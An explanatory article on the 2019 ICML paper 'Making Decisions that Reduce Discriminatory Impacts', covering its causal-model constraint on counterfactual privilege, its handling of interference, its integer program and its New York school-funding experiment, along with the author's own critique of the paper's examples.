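# "Making Decisions that Reduce Discriminatory Impacts" by Kusner, Russell, Loftus and Silva (ICML 2019)

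## What problem does the paper address?

*Making Decisions that Reduce Discriminatory Impacts* (2019) is a machine-learning paper by Matt Kusner, Chris Russell, Joshua Loftus and Ricardo Silva about how to distribute a limited amount of help in a society that already treats groups unequally. They claim that a decision-maker with a model of the causes at work can maximise the total benefit of the help while capping the benefit that anyone gets because of a protected attribute (a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination). The paper was presented as a talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Long Beach, California. They had set out most of the method in a June 2018 preprint, *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, but described its purpose differently there.

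The paper belongs to algorithmic fairness, the study of how to keep automated decisions about loans, insurance or bail from disadvantaging people by race or sex. Most early work put statistical conditions on predictions, and these conditions turned out to conflict. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known dispute, over COMPAS, a score meant to predict whether a prisoner will re-offend. ProPublica accused its maker, Northpointe, of racial discrimination because the score's error rates differed by race. Northpointe replied that a given score meant the same chance of re-offending whatever the person's race. Both sides could be right, since a score can meet both standards only in special cases, such as perfect prediction. Loftus, Russell, Kusner and Silva concluded that one has to ask what causes a disparity.

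### Causes, interventions and counterfactuals

To answer it they use a structural causal model: a diagram of causes, with an equation for each variable that gives its value from its direct causes and unobserved factors. Picture a diagram with four points, for a person's race ($A$), professional qualifications ($X$), housing subsidy ($Z$) and income over the next ten years ($Y$). An arrow runs to income from each of the other three. In the preprint, Kusner and colleagues attach this equation to income, in thousands of dollars:

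$$Y = X + 100\,Z + 50\,Z \times \mathbb{I}(A = w) + U$$

$Z$ is 1 if the person gets a subsidy to move somewhere with convenient transport links, and 0 otherwise. The term $\mathbb{I}(A = w)$ is 1 for members of the majority group $w$ and 0 for members of the minority group $b$, and $U$ stands for unobserved factors, which average zero. A subsidy therefore adds \$100,000 to a minority person's income and \$150,000 to a majority person's. The extra \$50,000 reflects discrimination in the surrounding society, so the gap remains even if the office that grants the subsidy treats both groups equally.

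An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a value chosen by someone outside the system. Granting the subsidy sets $Z$ to 1 regardless of race or qualifications, so no arrows run into $Z$. In the 2019 paper, an intervention is help that a unit may receive. A unit is a person in the housing example and a school in the paper's New York example. The allocation $\mathbf{z}$ lists which units receive the help.

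A counterfactual is the value a variable would have taken for the same unit had some cause been different. The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised the method for computing one, which *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) lays out in three steps. Suppose a majority-group man has qualifications worth 300, received the subsidy and earned 470. The first step is to infer his unobserved $U$, which is 20 because the equation accounts for 450 of his income. The second is to change his race to $b$. The third is to recompute his income with the same $U$, which gives 300 + 100 + 20 = 420. He would have earned \$50,000 less had he belonged to the minority group. Because the calculation uses his own $U$, this result applies to him, not to the average minority applicant.

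Suppose the diagram also had an arrow from race to qualifications, because minority children went to worse schools. The recomputation would then have to change his qualifications first, and then use them to recompute his income. Variables that race affects, directly or through other variables, are its descendants. They are hard to handle because tracing a change of race through them requires a correct equation for each one. Loftus and colleagues acknowledge that data cannot fully supply these equations, because two sets of equations can predict the same result for every possible experiment and still imply different answers about what would have happened to a particular person.

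### From predictions to impacts

Counterfactual fairness, the test that the four proposed in 2017, applies this machinery to a prediction, written $\hat{Y}$. The prediction passes if

$$\Pr[\hat{Y}(a) = y \mid a, x] = \Pr[\hat{Y}(a') = y \mid a, x]$$

for every possible prediction $y$ and every other value $a'$ of the protected attribute. The part after the bar describes the person as they are, with attribute $a$ and features $x$. On the left is the distribution of predictions for that person. On the right is the distribution for the same person had their attribute been $a'$, with the consequences of the change followed through the diagram. The two have to match.

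A predictor can fail the test even if it ignores race. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer predicting accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one race also like red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer who sets premiums by car colour alone will overcharge that race without using race as an input. This fails the test because changing a driver's race would change the likely colour of their car, and therefore their premium. In a linear model, the insurer can fix this by using both race and car colour, which together isolate aggressiveness. In general, the most straightforward way to pass is to predict only from variables that are not descendants of the protected attribute.

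A designer chooses $\hat{Y}$ and so can always pass this test, if only by predicting the same thing for everybody. But the designer doesn't control the real outcomes. Suppose prejudiced employers turn some people away because of their race, and some of those people then default on loans. A counterfactually fair score leaves out the influence of race, but the employers are still prejudiced and the defaults still happen. Kusner and colleagues conceded in the preprint that their earlier method dealt with such an injustice only indirectly, in the hope that fairer predictions would change things in the long run. Checking whether they would requires many years of data on how people used the predictions, or many assumptions about how society changes.

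The 2019 paper therefore turns to quantities that nobody can simply set. Kusner and colleagues define an impact as a real-world event caused jointly by decisions that somebody controls, often through an algorithm, and by factors outside that control, such as social conditions or other people's choices, which may themselves be biased. In their example, a university decides whom to admit to its law school, but not whether those students graduate, what they earn five years later or how easily they can repay their loans. Even if its admissions decisions passed the 2017 test, salaries could still differ by race, because employers set them.

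The authors call the task of reducing discrimination in such results the discriminatory impact problem, as opposed to the discriminatory prediction problem. The two problems differ in how much control the decision-maker has over the result. A school, for example, can influence its graduates' salaries but can't set them. If it could, it would only have to choose non-discriminatory salaries, and the impact problem would reduce to the prediction problem.

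Unlike a predictor, which has a target to match, a decision-maker also has to say which results are good. Equality alone is a poor guide. In the preprint, Kusner and colleagues give the example of a policy that removes unfairness by crashing the economy until everyone's income is zero. They therefore treat higher values of $Y$ as better and look for the allocation with the largest expected total within a budget, subject to their cap on benefit due to the protected attribute. In the lecture *Statistical aspects of algorithmic fairness*, Loftus (2020) describes the advance over the 2017 work as a modelling one, in which the causal diagram includes a separate variable, $Z$, for the action people will take based on a prediction.

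### When helping one person affects another

Helping one unit can also change the impact on another, which is called interference. Researchers who study cause and effect have usually assumed that it does not occur. Ogburn and VanderWeele (2014), in *Causal Diagrams for Interference*, point out that this assumption is often implausible. With infectious disease, for example, treating one person may protect others. The assumption remains common, and *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) makes it when modeling college admissions under a budget, a setting close to the one in Kusner et al.

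The preprint's housing example shows what the assumption can hide. Kusner and colleagues add a term to the income equation under which a person without a subsidy loses \$10,000 for each majority-group neighbour who moves away with one, as property prices fall and the neighbourhood decays. A person's income "with" or "without" the subsidy then has no single value, because it also depends on who else got one. Kusner and colleagues therefore write the impact on unit $i$ as $Y^{(i)}(a^{(i)}, \mathbf{z})$, a function of the unit's protected attribute and of the whole allocation. It is unusual to allow hypothetical changes to both. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* sorts causal definitions of fairness into those based on a different decision and those based on a different protected attribute.

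A fully general model of how interventions spill over between units would be hopeless to estimate, so Kusner and colleagues restrict it. They give each unit a fixed list of neighbours in advance, and only interventions on those neighbours can spill over onto it. They also don't model effects of one unit's outcome on another's, which Ogburn and VanderWeele call contagion and distinguish from a direct effect of one person's treatment on another person. If a woman's subsidy raises her income and she then hires a neighbour, the model can include the total effect of her subsidy on his income, but it does not separately represent the effect of her income on his. The total effect is enough for choosing an allocation, but a housing department could not use it to predict what would happen if her income rose for some other reason.

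The fixed list is the more awkward restriction, because a treatment can change who affects whom. Ogburn and VanderWeele describe a further mechanism, allocational interference, in which the treatment sorts people into groups whose members then affect one another, as when a school assigns children to classrooms. A subsidy for moving house similarly changes who lives near whom, but a list drawn up beforehand records only the old neighbourhood. Schools do not move, so they suit the method better than the housing example that introduces it.

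### The paper among its contemporaries

Several research groups had noticed at about the same time that fair predictions need not lead to fair results. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) modelled a bank whose borrowers' credit scores rise when they repay and fall when they default. Requiring the bank to lend to two groups at equal rates, or at equal rates among people who would repay, could raise, lower or not change the disadvantaged group's average score. Under a mild assumption, lending purely for profit never lowered it. Their model requires assumptions about how a loan changes a score but not about how race affects anything, and they present this as an advantage over causal methods like the 2017 method.

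Human judgement can also affect what results from a prediction. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 people recruited online to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to break the terms of pretrial release, some with the help of an algorithm's risk score. The scores were well calibrated, but their influence towards a higher estimate was 25.9% stronger when the defendant was black. The participants were laypeople, so this figure may not apply to judges.

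*Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action* (Kannan, Roth and Ziani, 2018) studies a college that controls admissions and grading but not hiring. If the college is selective enough and withholds grades, it can make a student's chance of getting a job depend on ability and not on group. If it reports informative grades to employers whose hiring costs differ, no admissions rule that rewards higher exam scores can achieve this unless it admits nobody.

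*Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2018) is the closest work in method. It also uses causal models to choose decisions whose outcomes are partly outside the policy-maker's control. Its running example is a child-welfare hotline deciding which calls warrant a visit. Nabi et al. block particular causal paths from race to the decision or its outcome, and leave it to policy-makers, legal experts or the public to say which paths are impermissible. Kusner et al. treat every path from race to impact as suspect by default.

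Kusner and colleagues claim that their approach is more general than the Kannan model, which they regard as tailored to its own setting. They formulate the impact problem for any structural causal model with neighbour-based interference and provide an integer program that finds the best allocation. They try the method out on calculus teaching in New York high schools. The claim of generality is fair, but someone still has to supply the causal model. In the preprint, they say that estimating the model is not their focus, and they take it as given from earlier experiments or observational data.

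The preprint made a more ambitious case for the method. In it, Kusner and colleagues called fair prediction "too little, too late" because members of disadvantaged groups have already lost opportunities by the time anyone collects training data. They argued that machine learning should help to change the unfairness in the system itself. The published version omits this argument and starts from the definition of impact. It also calls allocations "constrained" and "unconstrained" rather than fair and unfair, though the objective and the constraint are essentially the same in both versions.

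The later framing describes the method more accurately. Even in the preprint, Kusner and colleagues treat the income equation as fixed by society and hold that a decision-maker can change only its inputs. An allocation determines who gets the subsidy, but it doesn't remove the extra \$50,000 for majority-group movers from the equation.

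## How does the paper limit benefit that is due to race or sex?

Kusner and colleagues write the choice of whom to help as a constrained optimisation problem. With $n$ units and enough money to help $b$ of them, the decision-maker solves

$$\max_{\mathbf{z}\in\{0,1\}^n}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\left[Y^{(i)}(a^{(i)},\mathbf{z})\mid a^{(i)},x^{(i)}\right]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} z^{(i)}\le b \quad\text{and}\quad c_{ia'}<\tau\ \text{ for every unit } i \text{ and every value } a'.$$

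The first line is the total expected impact, given each unit's protected attribute $a^{(i)}$ and features $x^{(i)}$. The quantity $c_{ia'}$ is the unit's counterfactual privilege:

$$c_{ia'}=\mathbb{E}\left[Y^{(i)}(a^{(i)},\mathbf{z})\mid a^{(i)},x^{(i)}\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[Y^{(i)}(a',\mathbf{z})\mid a^{(i)},x^{(i)}\right]$$

The first term is the unit's expected impact under the allocation $\mathbf{z}$. The second is the impact the same unit could expect, under the same allocation, had its protected attribute been $a'$. The decision-maker chooses the cap $\tau$, which is measured in the same units as the impact. If the impact is income and $\tau$ is \$10,000, nobody's expected income may be \$10,000 or more above what it would have been had they been of another race.

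The cap applies to every unit, including those that receive no help. It covers the comparison with each other value of the protected attribute. For example, if there are three racial groups and a person is better off than they would have been in a second group but worse off than in the third, the cap limits only the advantage over the second.

### From equality to a cap

The subtraction comes from the 2017 test, counterfactual fairness, which requires a person's actual and counterfactual predictions to be equal. In the preprint, Kusner and colleagues point out that a decision-maker with only partial control over an outcome cannot guarantee this, so they cap the difference instead. They add that a practitioner can solve the problem for a range of $\tau$ values, rather than choosing one, and report how much total benefit is lost at each.

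They are also looser than the 2017 test because they compare expected values rather than whole distributions. Suppose a majority-group member with a subsidy is certain to earn \$100,000, but as a minority-group member would have had an even chance of \$200,000 or nothing. The counterfactual privilege is zero, so this person passes under any positive cap, even though the minority version faces a large risk because of race.

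Because of interference, both terms of the subtraction contain the whole allocation. An official therefore can't approve one person's subsidy in isolation, since whether it passes may depend on who else gets one.

The cap is one-sided. A unit may be any amount worse off because of its protected attribute, but it must be less than $\tau$ better off. Kusner and colleagues considered bounding the absolute difference, which would have been closer to counterfactual fairness. They rejected this because an absolute bound penalises people who would have done better had their race been different, and these people are already disadvantaged.

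The published version allows $\tau$ to be zero. Taken literally, the strict inequality would then fail even for a unit whose race makes no difference, since zero is not less than zero. The preprint avoids this by requiring $\tau$ to be positive. It is sensible to read $\tau = 0$ as meaning that nobody may gain anything from their race.

### One subsidy, two applicants

The preprint's income equation illustrates the cap with a single subsidy and two applicants, one from the minority group $b$ and one from the majority group $w$. The example assumes for now that race does not affect qualifications. Subsidising the majority applicant adds 150,000 dollars to total income, and subsidising the minority applicant adds 100,000 dollars. An office that seeks only to maximise total income will choose the majority applicant.

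Kusner and colleagues say this result holds if the minority applicant is less than 50 units ahead in qualifications, but the result follows from their equation without that condition. Qualifications add the same amount to the total whoever gets the subsidy, so the majority applicant gets the subsidy however large the gap is.

If the majority applicant gets the subsidy, their expected income is 50 higher than it would be if they belonged to the minority group and had the same subsidy. This counterfactual privilege of 50 exceeds the cap of $\tau = 10$, so the subsidy can't go to them. If the minority applicant gets the subsidy instead, her privilege is 100 − 150 = −50, and the majority applicant's is zero because race affects income in this equation only for people with a subsidy. Both values are below the cap, so the subsidy goes to the minority applicant, and total income is \$50,000 lower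 than it could have been. Any positive cap up to 50 gives the same result, and any cap above 50 has no effect.

If the bound in the same example applied to the absolute value, the minority applicant's −50 would break it, as the majority applicant's 50 does. At $\tau = 10$ the only permitted allocation would be to subsidise nobody.

The preprint's interference term subtracts 10 from the benefit of anyone whom a majority-group mover leaves behind. Subsidising the majority applicant then adds 150 − 10 = 140 to the total, so the cap reduces the total by 40 instead of 50. The minority applicant bears this loss, but it doesn't change anyone's counterfactual privilege. She would have lost the same 10 if she had belonged to the majority group and still stayed behind, because the counterfactual changes only her race, not her neighbour's.

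Harm of this kind therefore affects the decision only by reducing the total. In a big enough neighbourhood, that reduction determines who gets the subsidy. With seven residents and one subsidy, the other six lose 10 each if a majority-group resident leaves. Subsidising that resident then adds only 90 to the total, compared with 100 for a minority-group resident, so the office would choose the minority-group resident even without a cap.

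### The published example

Kusner and colleagues use four annual incomes in place of the equation. Person 1 belongs to the majority group and person 2 to the minority group, and they have the same qualifications. If person 1 gets the only subsidy, person 1 will earn \$100,000 and person 2 \$10,000. If person 2 gets it, person 1 will earn \$60,000 and person 2 \$50,000. The total is \$110,000 either way, so the two options tie on the objective, and the cap determines who gets the subsidy.

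Since the two people differ only in race, Kusner and colleagues treat them as "reasonable approximations" to counterfactual versions of each other. They set $\tau$ to zero. If person 1 gets the subsidy, person 1's income minus person 2's gives a privilege of \$90,000, which violates the constraint. If person 2 gets it, person 2's income minus person 1's is −\$10,000, which satisfies the constraint.

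But they check the constraint only for person 2, and it applies to everybody. The same comparison gives person 1 a privilege of \$60,000 − \$50,000 = \$10,000, so subsidising person 2 also violates the constraint at $\tau = 0$. The example would have worked with a cap somewhat above \$10,000, which allows the subsidy to person 2 and still rules out the subsidy to person 1.

The comparison is also wrong. The definition uses the same allocation in both terms, so a person who has a subsidy in reality also has one in the counterfactual. When only person 1 has a subsidy, subtracting person 2's income compares a person with a subsidy to one without, so the \$90,000 mixes the effects of race and the subsidy.

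It is better to compare person 1 with a subsidy to person 2 with a subsidy, who earns \$50,000. Person 1's privilege is then \$50,000. If person 2 gets the subsidy, person 1 goes without and earns \$60,000. Person 2 earns \$10,000 when going without, so person 1's privilege is again \$50,000.

| | Person 1 gets the subsidy | Person 2 gets the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Income of person 1 (majority) | \$100,000 | \$60,000 |
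| Income of person 2 (minority) | \$10,000 | \$50,000 |
| Total income | \$110,000 | \$110,000 |
| Person 1's privilege, using person 2's income under the same allocation | \$90,000 | \$10,000 |
| Person 1's privilege, using person 2's income in the same position | \$50,000 | \$50,000 |

In the corrected comparison, the cap cannot allow one choice and exclude the other, because a $\tau$ of \$50,000 or less excludes both and a higher $\tau$ allows both.

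The last row is a calculation from the paper's four incomes, not a result that Kusner and colleagues report. The stand-ins are only approximate, because putting person 2 in person 1's position also changes the neighbour's race. The definition would keep that fixed, and it matters under the preprint's version of interference.

Matching people in this way has another limit. Loftus and colleagues explain that one person can stand in for another's counterfactual if the two are close on variables that the protected attribute does not affect. But the protected attribute may affect qualifications. Suppose better schools add 30 to the qualifications of every majority-group member. A majority applicant with qualifications of 300 would then have had 270 as a member of the minority group. A minority applicant with 300 reached that level without the better schools, and so is not a good stand-in for the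 majority applicant's counterfactual. Kusner and colleagues made this point in the supplement to their 2017 paper, where they distinguished comparing two people who have the same features from comparing one person with their own counterfactual.

The definition never compares two people, so none of this is a flaw in it. A full causal model, like the one in the preprint's example, removes the need for a stand-in.

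### A version with fewer assumptions

A full model is a lot to ask for, since it needs an equation for every feature that race affects. Kusner and colleagues call this "usually a very strong assumption" and offer a variation that avoids it:

$$c_{ia'}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}}\left[Y^{(i)}(a^{(i)},\mathbf{z})\mid a^{(i)},x^{(i)}_{\prec}\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}}\left[Y^{(i)}(a',\mathbf{z})\mid a^{(i)},x^{(i)}_{\prec}\right]$$

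Here $x_{\prec}$ stands for the features that are not descendants of the protected attribute. The model $\mathcal{M}$ leaves out everything the attribute affects except the impact.

In the housing example, the constraint no longer includes qualifications. A majority applicant with a subsidy now has a privilege of 80, of which 50 comes from the subsidy and 30 from the better schools. An analyst who kept qualifications in the model and held them at 300 would have found only 50. The variation captures the effect of the schools without an equation for it, because that effect is part of the overall income difference between the groups.

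The objective can still use qualifications, because predicting a person's actual income doesn't involve changing their race. The method therefore has two equations for the impact, one that uses all the features to compute the total and one that uses only the permitted features to check the cap.

With the new constraint, the remaining assumptions are easier to test. According to Kusner and colleagues, experiments could in principle estimate both the objective and the new constraint, whereas the original constraint generally needs assumptions that not even a randomised trial can check. (Later critics dispute whether an experiment could vary race.) In the preprint, Kusner and colleagues add that the analyst must be able to block confounding, meaning the influence of common causes of the protected attribute and the impact.

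The variation loses detail about individuals. In 2017, Kusner and colleagues warned that in many problems few, if any, observed features are unaffected by race or sex. In their example of law students, they could use neither admission test scores nor earlier grades, because they believed that race and sex biased both. If no features are left, the constraint assigns the same privilege to every majority-group applicant in the same position, whatever their qualifications.

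Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. In 2018, Loftus and colleagues gave an example with two racial groups and an outcome of 0 or 1. Half the people would get 1 if they belonged to the first group and 0 if they belonged to the second, and the other half would get the reverse. Every person's outcome depends on race, but the average difference is zero. They used the example to criticize fairness tests that rely only on averages an experiment could measure. The constraint that the same four researchers proposed a year later is open to the same objection.

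The variation does avoid another of their 2018 criticisms, because it doesn't hold fixed any feature that race affects. They argued that holding such a feature fixed amounts to comparing different people who happen to share it.

### When no allocation passes

With the better schools, a majority applicant has a privilege of 30 even without a subsidy, so every allocation exceeds the cap of $\tau = 10$, including the one that helps the minority applicant and the one that helps nobody. This happens because the cap applies to all the advantage a unit has under an allocation, including any the allocation did not create.

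The preprint has a bare version of this case:

$$Y=\mathbb{I}(A=w)+Z+U$$

A majority-group member is always 1 ahead of their minority-group counterfactual, no matter who gets help, so no allocation is feasible if $\tau$ is below 1. Kusner and colleagues attribute this to an "ineffective class of interventions", not to their definition, and say that only better design in the real world can fix it.

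That is only partly convincing. In this equation, help raises anyone's outcome by 1, as much as belonging to the majority group does. With a large enough budget, an office could help every minority-group member and no one else, which would make the two groups' average outcomes equal. That allocation would still violate the constraint, because the constraint compares each majority-group member with a minority-group version of the same person who also goes without help. Kusner and colleagues say that the constraint excludes allocations under which a person gains too much from the interaction of the allocation and the protected attribute, but this describes a narrower constraint than the one they wrote down. The additive equation has no such interaction, and their constraint still excludes every allocation.

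Silva later worked on an approach closer to that description. Gultchin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Pragmatic Fairness*, split the expected outcome into three parts, which in the notation used here are

$$f(a,x)+h(z,x)+g(a,z,x).$$

The part $f$ may differ between groups, but no policy can change it. The part $h$ responds to the policy in the same way for every group. The part $g$ covers effects of the policy that depend on the protected attribute. The paper's main constraint limits only the difference in average $g$ between groups. In the additive equation $g$ can be zero, so every allocation satisfies the constraint. In the preprint's housing equation $g$ is the extra 50 for majority-group members with a subsidy, so under a tight limit the subsidy still goes to the minority applicant.

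This depends on how the analyst divides up the outcome. Gultchin and colleagues note that one can always set $f$ and $h$ to zero and put the whole outcome into $g$. The constraint then limits the whole gap in average outcomes between groups, including the part that no policy can change. They also propose an alternative that requires the gains over the existing policy to have the same distribution in every group. This alternative ignores existing advantages, but it would forbid the office in the additive example from closing the gap by helping only the minority group.

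A cap can also be impossible to meet with real data. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2021) applied the 2019 method to 490 New York public schools. The impact was the share of students taking a college entrance exam, and the budget covered 100 schools. No allocation met a cap $\tau$ below 0.567, so even the strictest feasible cap allowed a school's expected exam-taking rate to be almost 57 percentage points higher than it would have been with a different racial make-up. In the equation that Bynum and colleagues used, race affects exam-taking through four terms, and the allocation changes only one of them.

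## How is the best allocation computed, and what did it choose for New York schools?

In the New York example, there are 345 high schools and money for 25 of them. There are roughly $10^{38}$ ways to choose the 25, so a computer that checked a billion a second would need more than $10^{21}$ years to try them all.

Without interference, each school would gain a fixed amount from a grant, regardless of which other schools got one, and its counterfactual privilege (how much better off it is than it would be with a different racial make-up) would depend only on its own grant. An official could then rule out any grant that would push a school's privilege over the cap, rank the rest by gain and fund the top 25, without trying every possible allocation.

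Ranking schools by how much each would benefit from a grant doesn't work when there is interference, because a grant to one school changes the benefit of a grant to a nearby school. If pupils at two schools can share a class, funding both may add little more than funding one. Kusner and colleagues state that finding the best allocation is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Their own procedure takes exponential time in the worst case.

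Kusner and colleagues still want the exact optimum, arguing in the preprint that an approximate solution could be unfair where the best one is fair. That holds only for approximations that might break the cap, for example by rounding off fractional grants. An allocation that respects the cap but misses the best total is just as fair by their definition, though it helps less.

### Listing the patterns

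Optimisation software works well on linear problems, in which the variables are only multiplied by fixed numbers and added up. Interference makes the problem nonlinear, because the effect of one grant depends on another. Kusner and colleagues handle this by calculating the effect of every relevant combination of grants in advance.

Each unit's impact depends on which units in a short, fixed list of $K$ neighbours receive help. The list has to include the unit itself, or the help it receives wouldn't count. There are $2^K$ possible patterns of who on the list receives help and who doesn't. The causal model gives the unit's expected impact under each pattern before the optimisation begins, so these impacts enter the program as constants. Each pattern also has an indicator variable that should equal 1 if the pattern occurs and 0 otherwise.

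Suppose that two schools are on school 1's list, itself and school 2. Write $z_1$ and $z_2$ for their grants. With invented exam-taking rates, school 1's table might look like this:

| Who gets a grant | Exam-taking at school 1 | The indicator can be at most |
|---|---|---|
| Neither school | 40% | $1-z_1$ and $1-z_2$ |
| School 1 only | 50% | $z_1$ and $1-z_2$ |
| School 2 only | 45% | $1-z_1$ and $z_2$ |
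| Both schools | 52% | $z_1$ and $z_2$ |

If only school 2 gets a grant, then $z_1=0$ and $z_2=1$. The indicator for "neither school" can't exceed $1-z_2=0$, and the indicators for "school 1 only" and "both schools" can't exceed $z_1=0$. The program requires the four indicators to add up to 1, so the indicator for "school 2 only" has to be 1, and school 1 adds 45% to the total.

For $n$ units, the full program is

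$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\mathbf{z},\,\mathbf{H}}\quad & \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{2^K} h_{ij}\,\xi_{ij}(a^{(i)})\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{j=1}^{2^K} h_{ij}\left[\xi^{\prec}_{ij}(a^{(i)})-\xi^{\prec}_{ij}(a')\right]<\tau \quad\text{for all } i, a'\\
& h_{ij}\le z^{(k)} \ \text{ if pattern } j \text{ gives help to neighbour } k\\
& h_{ij}\le 1-z^{(k)} \ \text{ if pattern } j \text{ gives none to neighbour } k\\
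& \sum_{j=1}^{2^K} h_{ij}=1 \ \text{ for all } i,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} z^{(i)}\le b
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\xi_{ij}(a^{(i)})$ is unit $i$'s expected impact under pattern $j$, and $h_{ij}$ is that pattern's indicator. The symbol $\prec$ marks expectations that use only features the protected attribute does not affect. The cap is linear for the same reason as the objective, since the analyst can compute the privilege under each pattern beforehand.

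The program is "mixed-integer" because only the grants have to be whole numbers. The preprint also required whole-number indicators, but the published version allows any value between 0 and 1. This doesn't change the best allocation, because the limits force every indicator to 0 or 1 once the grants are fixed, as in the example. It also reduces the number of yes-or-no decisions from thousands to 345.

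Solvers for such programs usually begin by allowing fractional grants, which makes the problem easy and gives an upper limit on the achievable total. They then fix grants at 0 or 1, a few at a time, and discard any partial assignment whose upper limit is below the total of the best allocation found so far. Kusner and colleagues used a commercial solver, Gurobi, and report that it took under five minutes in every setting. The detailed run times are in a supplement, and the code is on GitHub.

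The equation for $Y$ only needs to supply the values in the table, so it can take any form, including products and thresholds. In slides for a 2021 talk, Kusner and colleagues say the program "can accommodate any formulation of impact". They also sketch a use in which a regulator chooses which banks to audit and the impact is the percentage of successful loans.

This freedom makes the table large, because each extra neighbour doubles its size. A list of 5 neighbours needs 32 patterns per school, and a list of 10 needs 1,024. A list of 20 needs more than a million, or about 360 million indicators for 345 schools. The method therefore suits schools that share classes with a few others nearby, but it would not suit an epidemic in which one person can infect hundreds.

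The program can also use other fairness rules if they are written as equalities or inequalities. The 2021 slides give two examples. A parity rule limits each racial group of schools to an equal share of the budget, rounded down. With 25 grants and three groups, each group can receive at most 8, which leaves one grant unspent. The other rule, labelled "minority outcomes", forbids grants to majority-group schools. Both rules are much easier to check because they don't need a counterfactual about race. But they restrict only who receives grants, so a majority-white school can still benefit from a grant to its neighbour.

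### A calculus teacher for 25 schools

Kusner and colleagues imagine that the US Department of Education will pay for calculus teachers at 25 New York City high schools, and they assume that every school that gets the money will offer calculus. The aim is to increase the number of pupils likely to go to college, measured by the share who take the SAT or ACT, the two main college entrance exams.

Most of the data come from the Civil Rights Data Collection, a federal survey that checks for discrimination in schools that receive Department of Education money. For each school, the dataset records the racial make-up, the number of full-time counsellors, the share of pupils taking the exams and whether the school offers calculus. It also records whether the school offers Advanced Placement (AP) or International Baccalaureate (IB) classes, two programmes of advanced courses.

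The model predicts exam-taking at school $i$ with this equation:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\left[Y^{(i)}(a,\mathbf{z})\right]={}&\alpha^{\top}a\max_{j\in N(i),\,z^{(j)}=1}s(i,j)\,C^{(j)}(\mathbf{z})+\beta^{\top}a\max_{j\in N(i),\,z^{(j)}=1}s(i,j)\,p^{(j)}\\
&+\gamma^{\top}a\,f^{(i)}+\theta^{\top}a
\end{aligned}$$

The vector $a$ holds the school's shares of black, Hispanic and white pupils. $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\theta$ each hold three numbers, one per group, so all four terms can differ by race. For example, $\alpha^{\top}a$ is the average of the numbers in $\alpha$, weighted by the school's racial make-up.

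- The $\alpha$ term is the effect of calculus. $C^{(j)}$ is 1 if school $j$ has a grant. $N(i)$ contains the five nearest schools and school $i$ itself, and $s(i,j)$ is the inverse of the distance between two schools. Only the closest funded class counts, so a second one further away adds nothing.
- The $\beta$ term does the same for AP and IB classes, with $p^{(j)}$ equal to 1 if school $j$ offers them.
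- The $\gamma$ term is the effect of the school's own counsellors, $f^{(i)}$.
- The $\theta$ term is a baseline that depends only on racial make-up.

Neither version of the paper gives a value for $s(i,i)$ in this equation, and it can't be an inverse distance because a school's distance from itself is zero. This value determines how much more a school gains from its own class than from a neighbour's. As printed, the $\beta$ term oddly counts AP and IB classes only at schools with a calculus grant, so giving a school a grant would also make its existing AP and IB classes count. In the preprint, the term covers every school on the list, funded or not, which makes more sense. The released code should show which version produced the results.

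To measure privilege, Kusner and colleagues compare each school with three imaginary versions of itself, in which the pupils are all black, all Hispanic or all white. These three are enough because the equation is linear in the racial shares, so its result for any other mix falls between the results for these extremes.

Suppose a funded school would have an exam-taking rate of 60% if its pupils were all white, 50% if all Hispanic and 45% if all black. If its pupils are 70% white, 20% Hispanic and 10% black, the model predicts a rate of 56.5%. The school's privilege is the gap between this and the all-black rate, 11.5 percentage points, so the grant would break a cap of $\tau=0.097$, or 9.7 points. If the pupils were instead 20% white, 50% Hispanic and 30% black, the predicted rate would be 50.5% and the privilege 5.5 points, which is within the 0.097 cap but above a cap of 0.034.

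### Which schools got the grants

Without the cap, 23 of the 25 grants go to majority-white schools in lower Manhattan and Brooklyn. At $\tau=0.034$, the tightest cap the paper describes, the grants go to majority-Hispanic and majority-black schools. As the cap loosens, majority-Hispanic schools first gain grants, then lose them to majority-white ones. By $\tau=0.097$, more majority-white schools receive grants than at the tightest cap, along with fewer majority-Hispanic schools and about as many majority-black ones. More of the grants also go to Staten Island.

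Kusner and colleagues had run the experiment differently in the preprint, where they gave each school a single race, that of its largest group.

| | Preprint (2018) | Published paper (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Race of a school | Its majority group | Shares of black, Hispanic and white pupils |
| No cap | All grants to majority-white schools | All but 2 to majority-white schools |
| Tightest cap described | $\tau=0.046$: majority-Hispanic and majority-black schools | $\tau=0.034$: majority-Hispanic and majority-black schools |
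| Looser cap | $\tau=0.084$: more majority-white, fewer majority-black, about as many majority-Hispanic | $\tau=0.097$: more majority-white, fewer majority-Hispanic, about as many majority-black |

In both the preprint and the published paper, a tight cap moves money away from majority-white schools. As the cap loosens, majority-black schools lose grants in the preprint, with only one still funded at $\tau=0.084$, whereas majority-Hispanic schools lose them in the published paper. The difference may come from how race was coded, though the printed $\beta$ term also changed. Such technical choices could affect which pupils get a calculus class.

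In the preprint, Kusner and colleagues also call it curious that many of the Manhattan schools funded without the cap are close to majority-Hispanic schools funded with it. Interference may explain this, because pupils from the majority-white school can also attend a class at the majority-Hispanic school nearby. The cap may therefore change where the class is held more than who can attend it.

An official would presumably want to know how much the cap reduces the number of exam-takers. Kusner and colleagues plot the total benefit with and without the cap, but don't state the difference in the text of either version of the paper. The total with a cap can't exceed the total without one, and it can't fall as $\tau$ rises, because a looser cap permits every allocation that a tighter one does.

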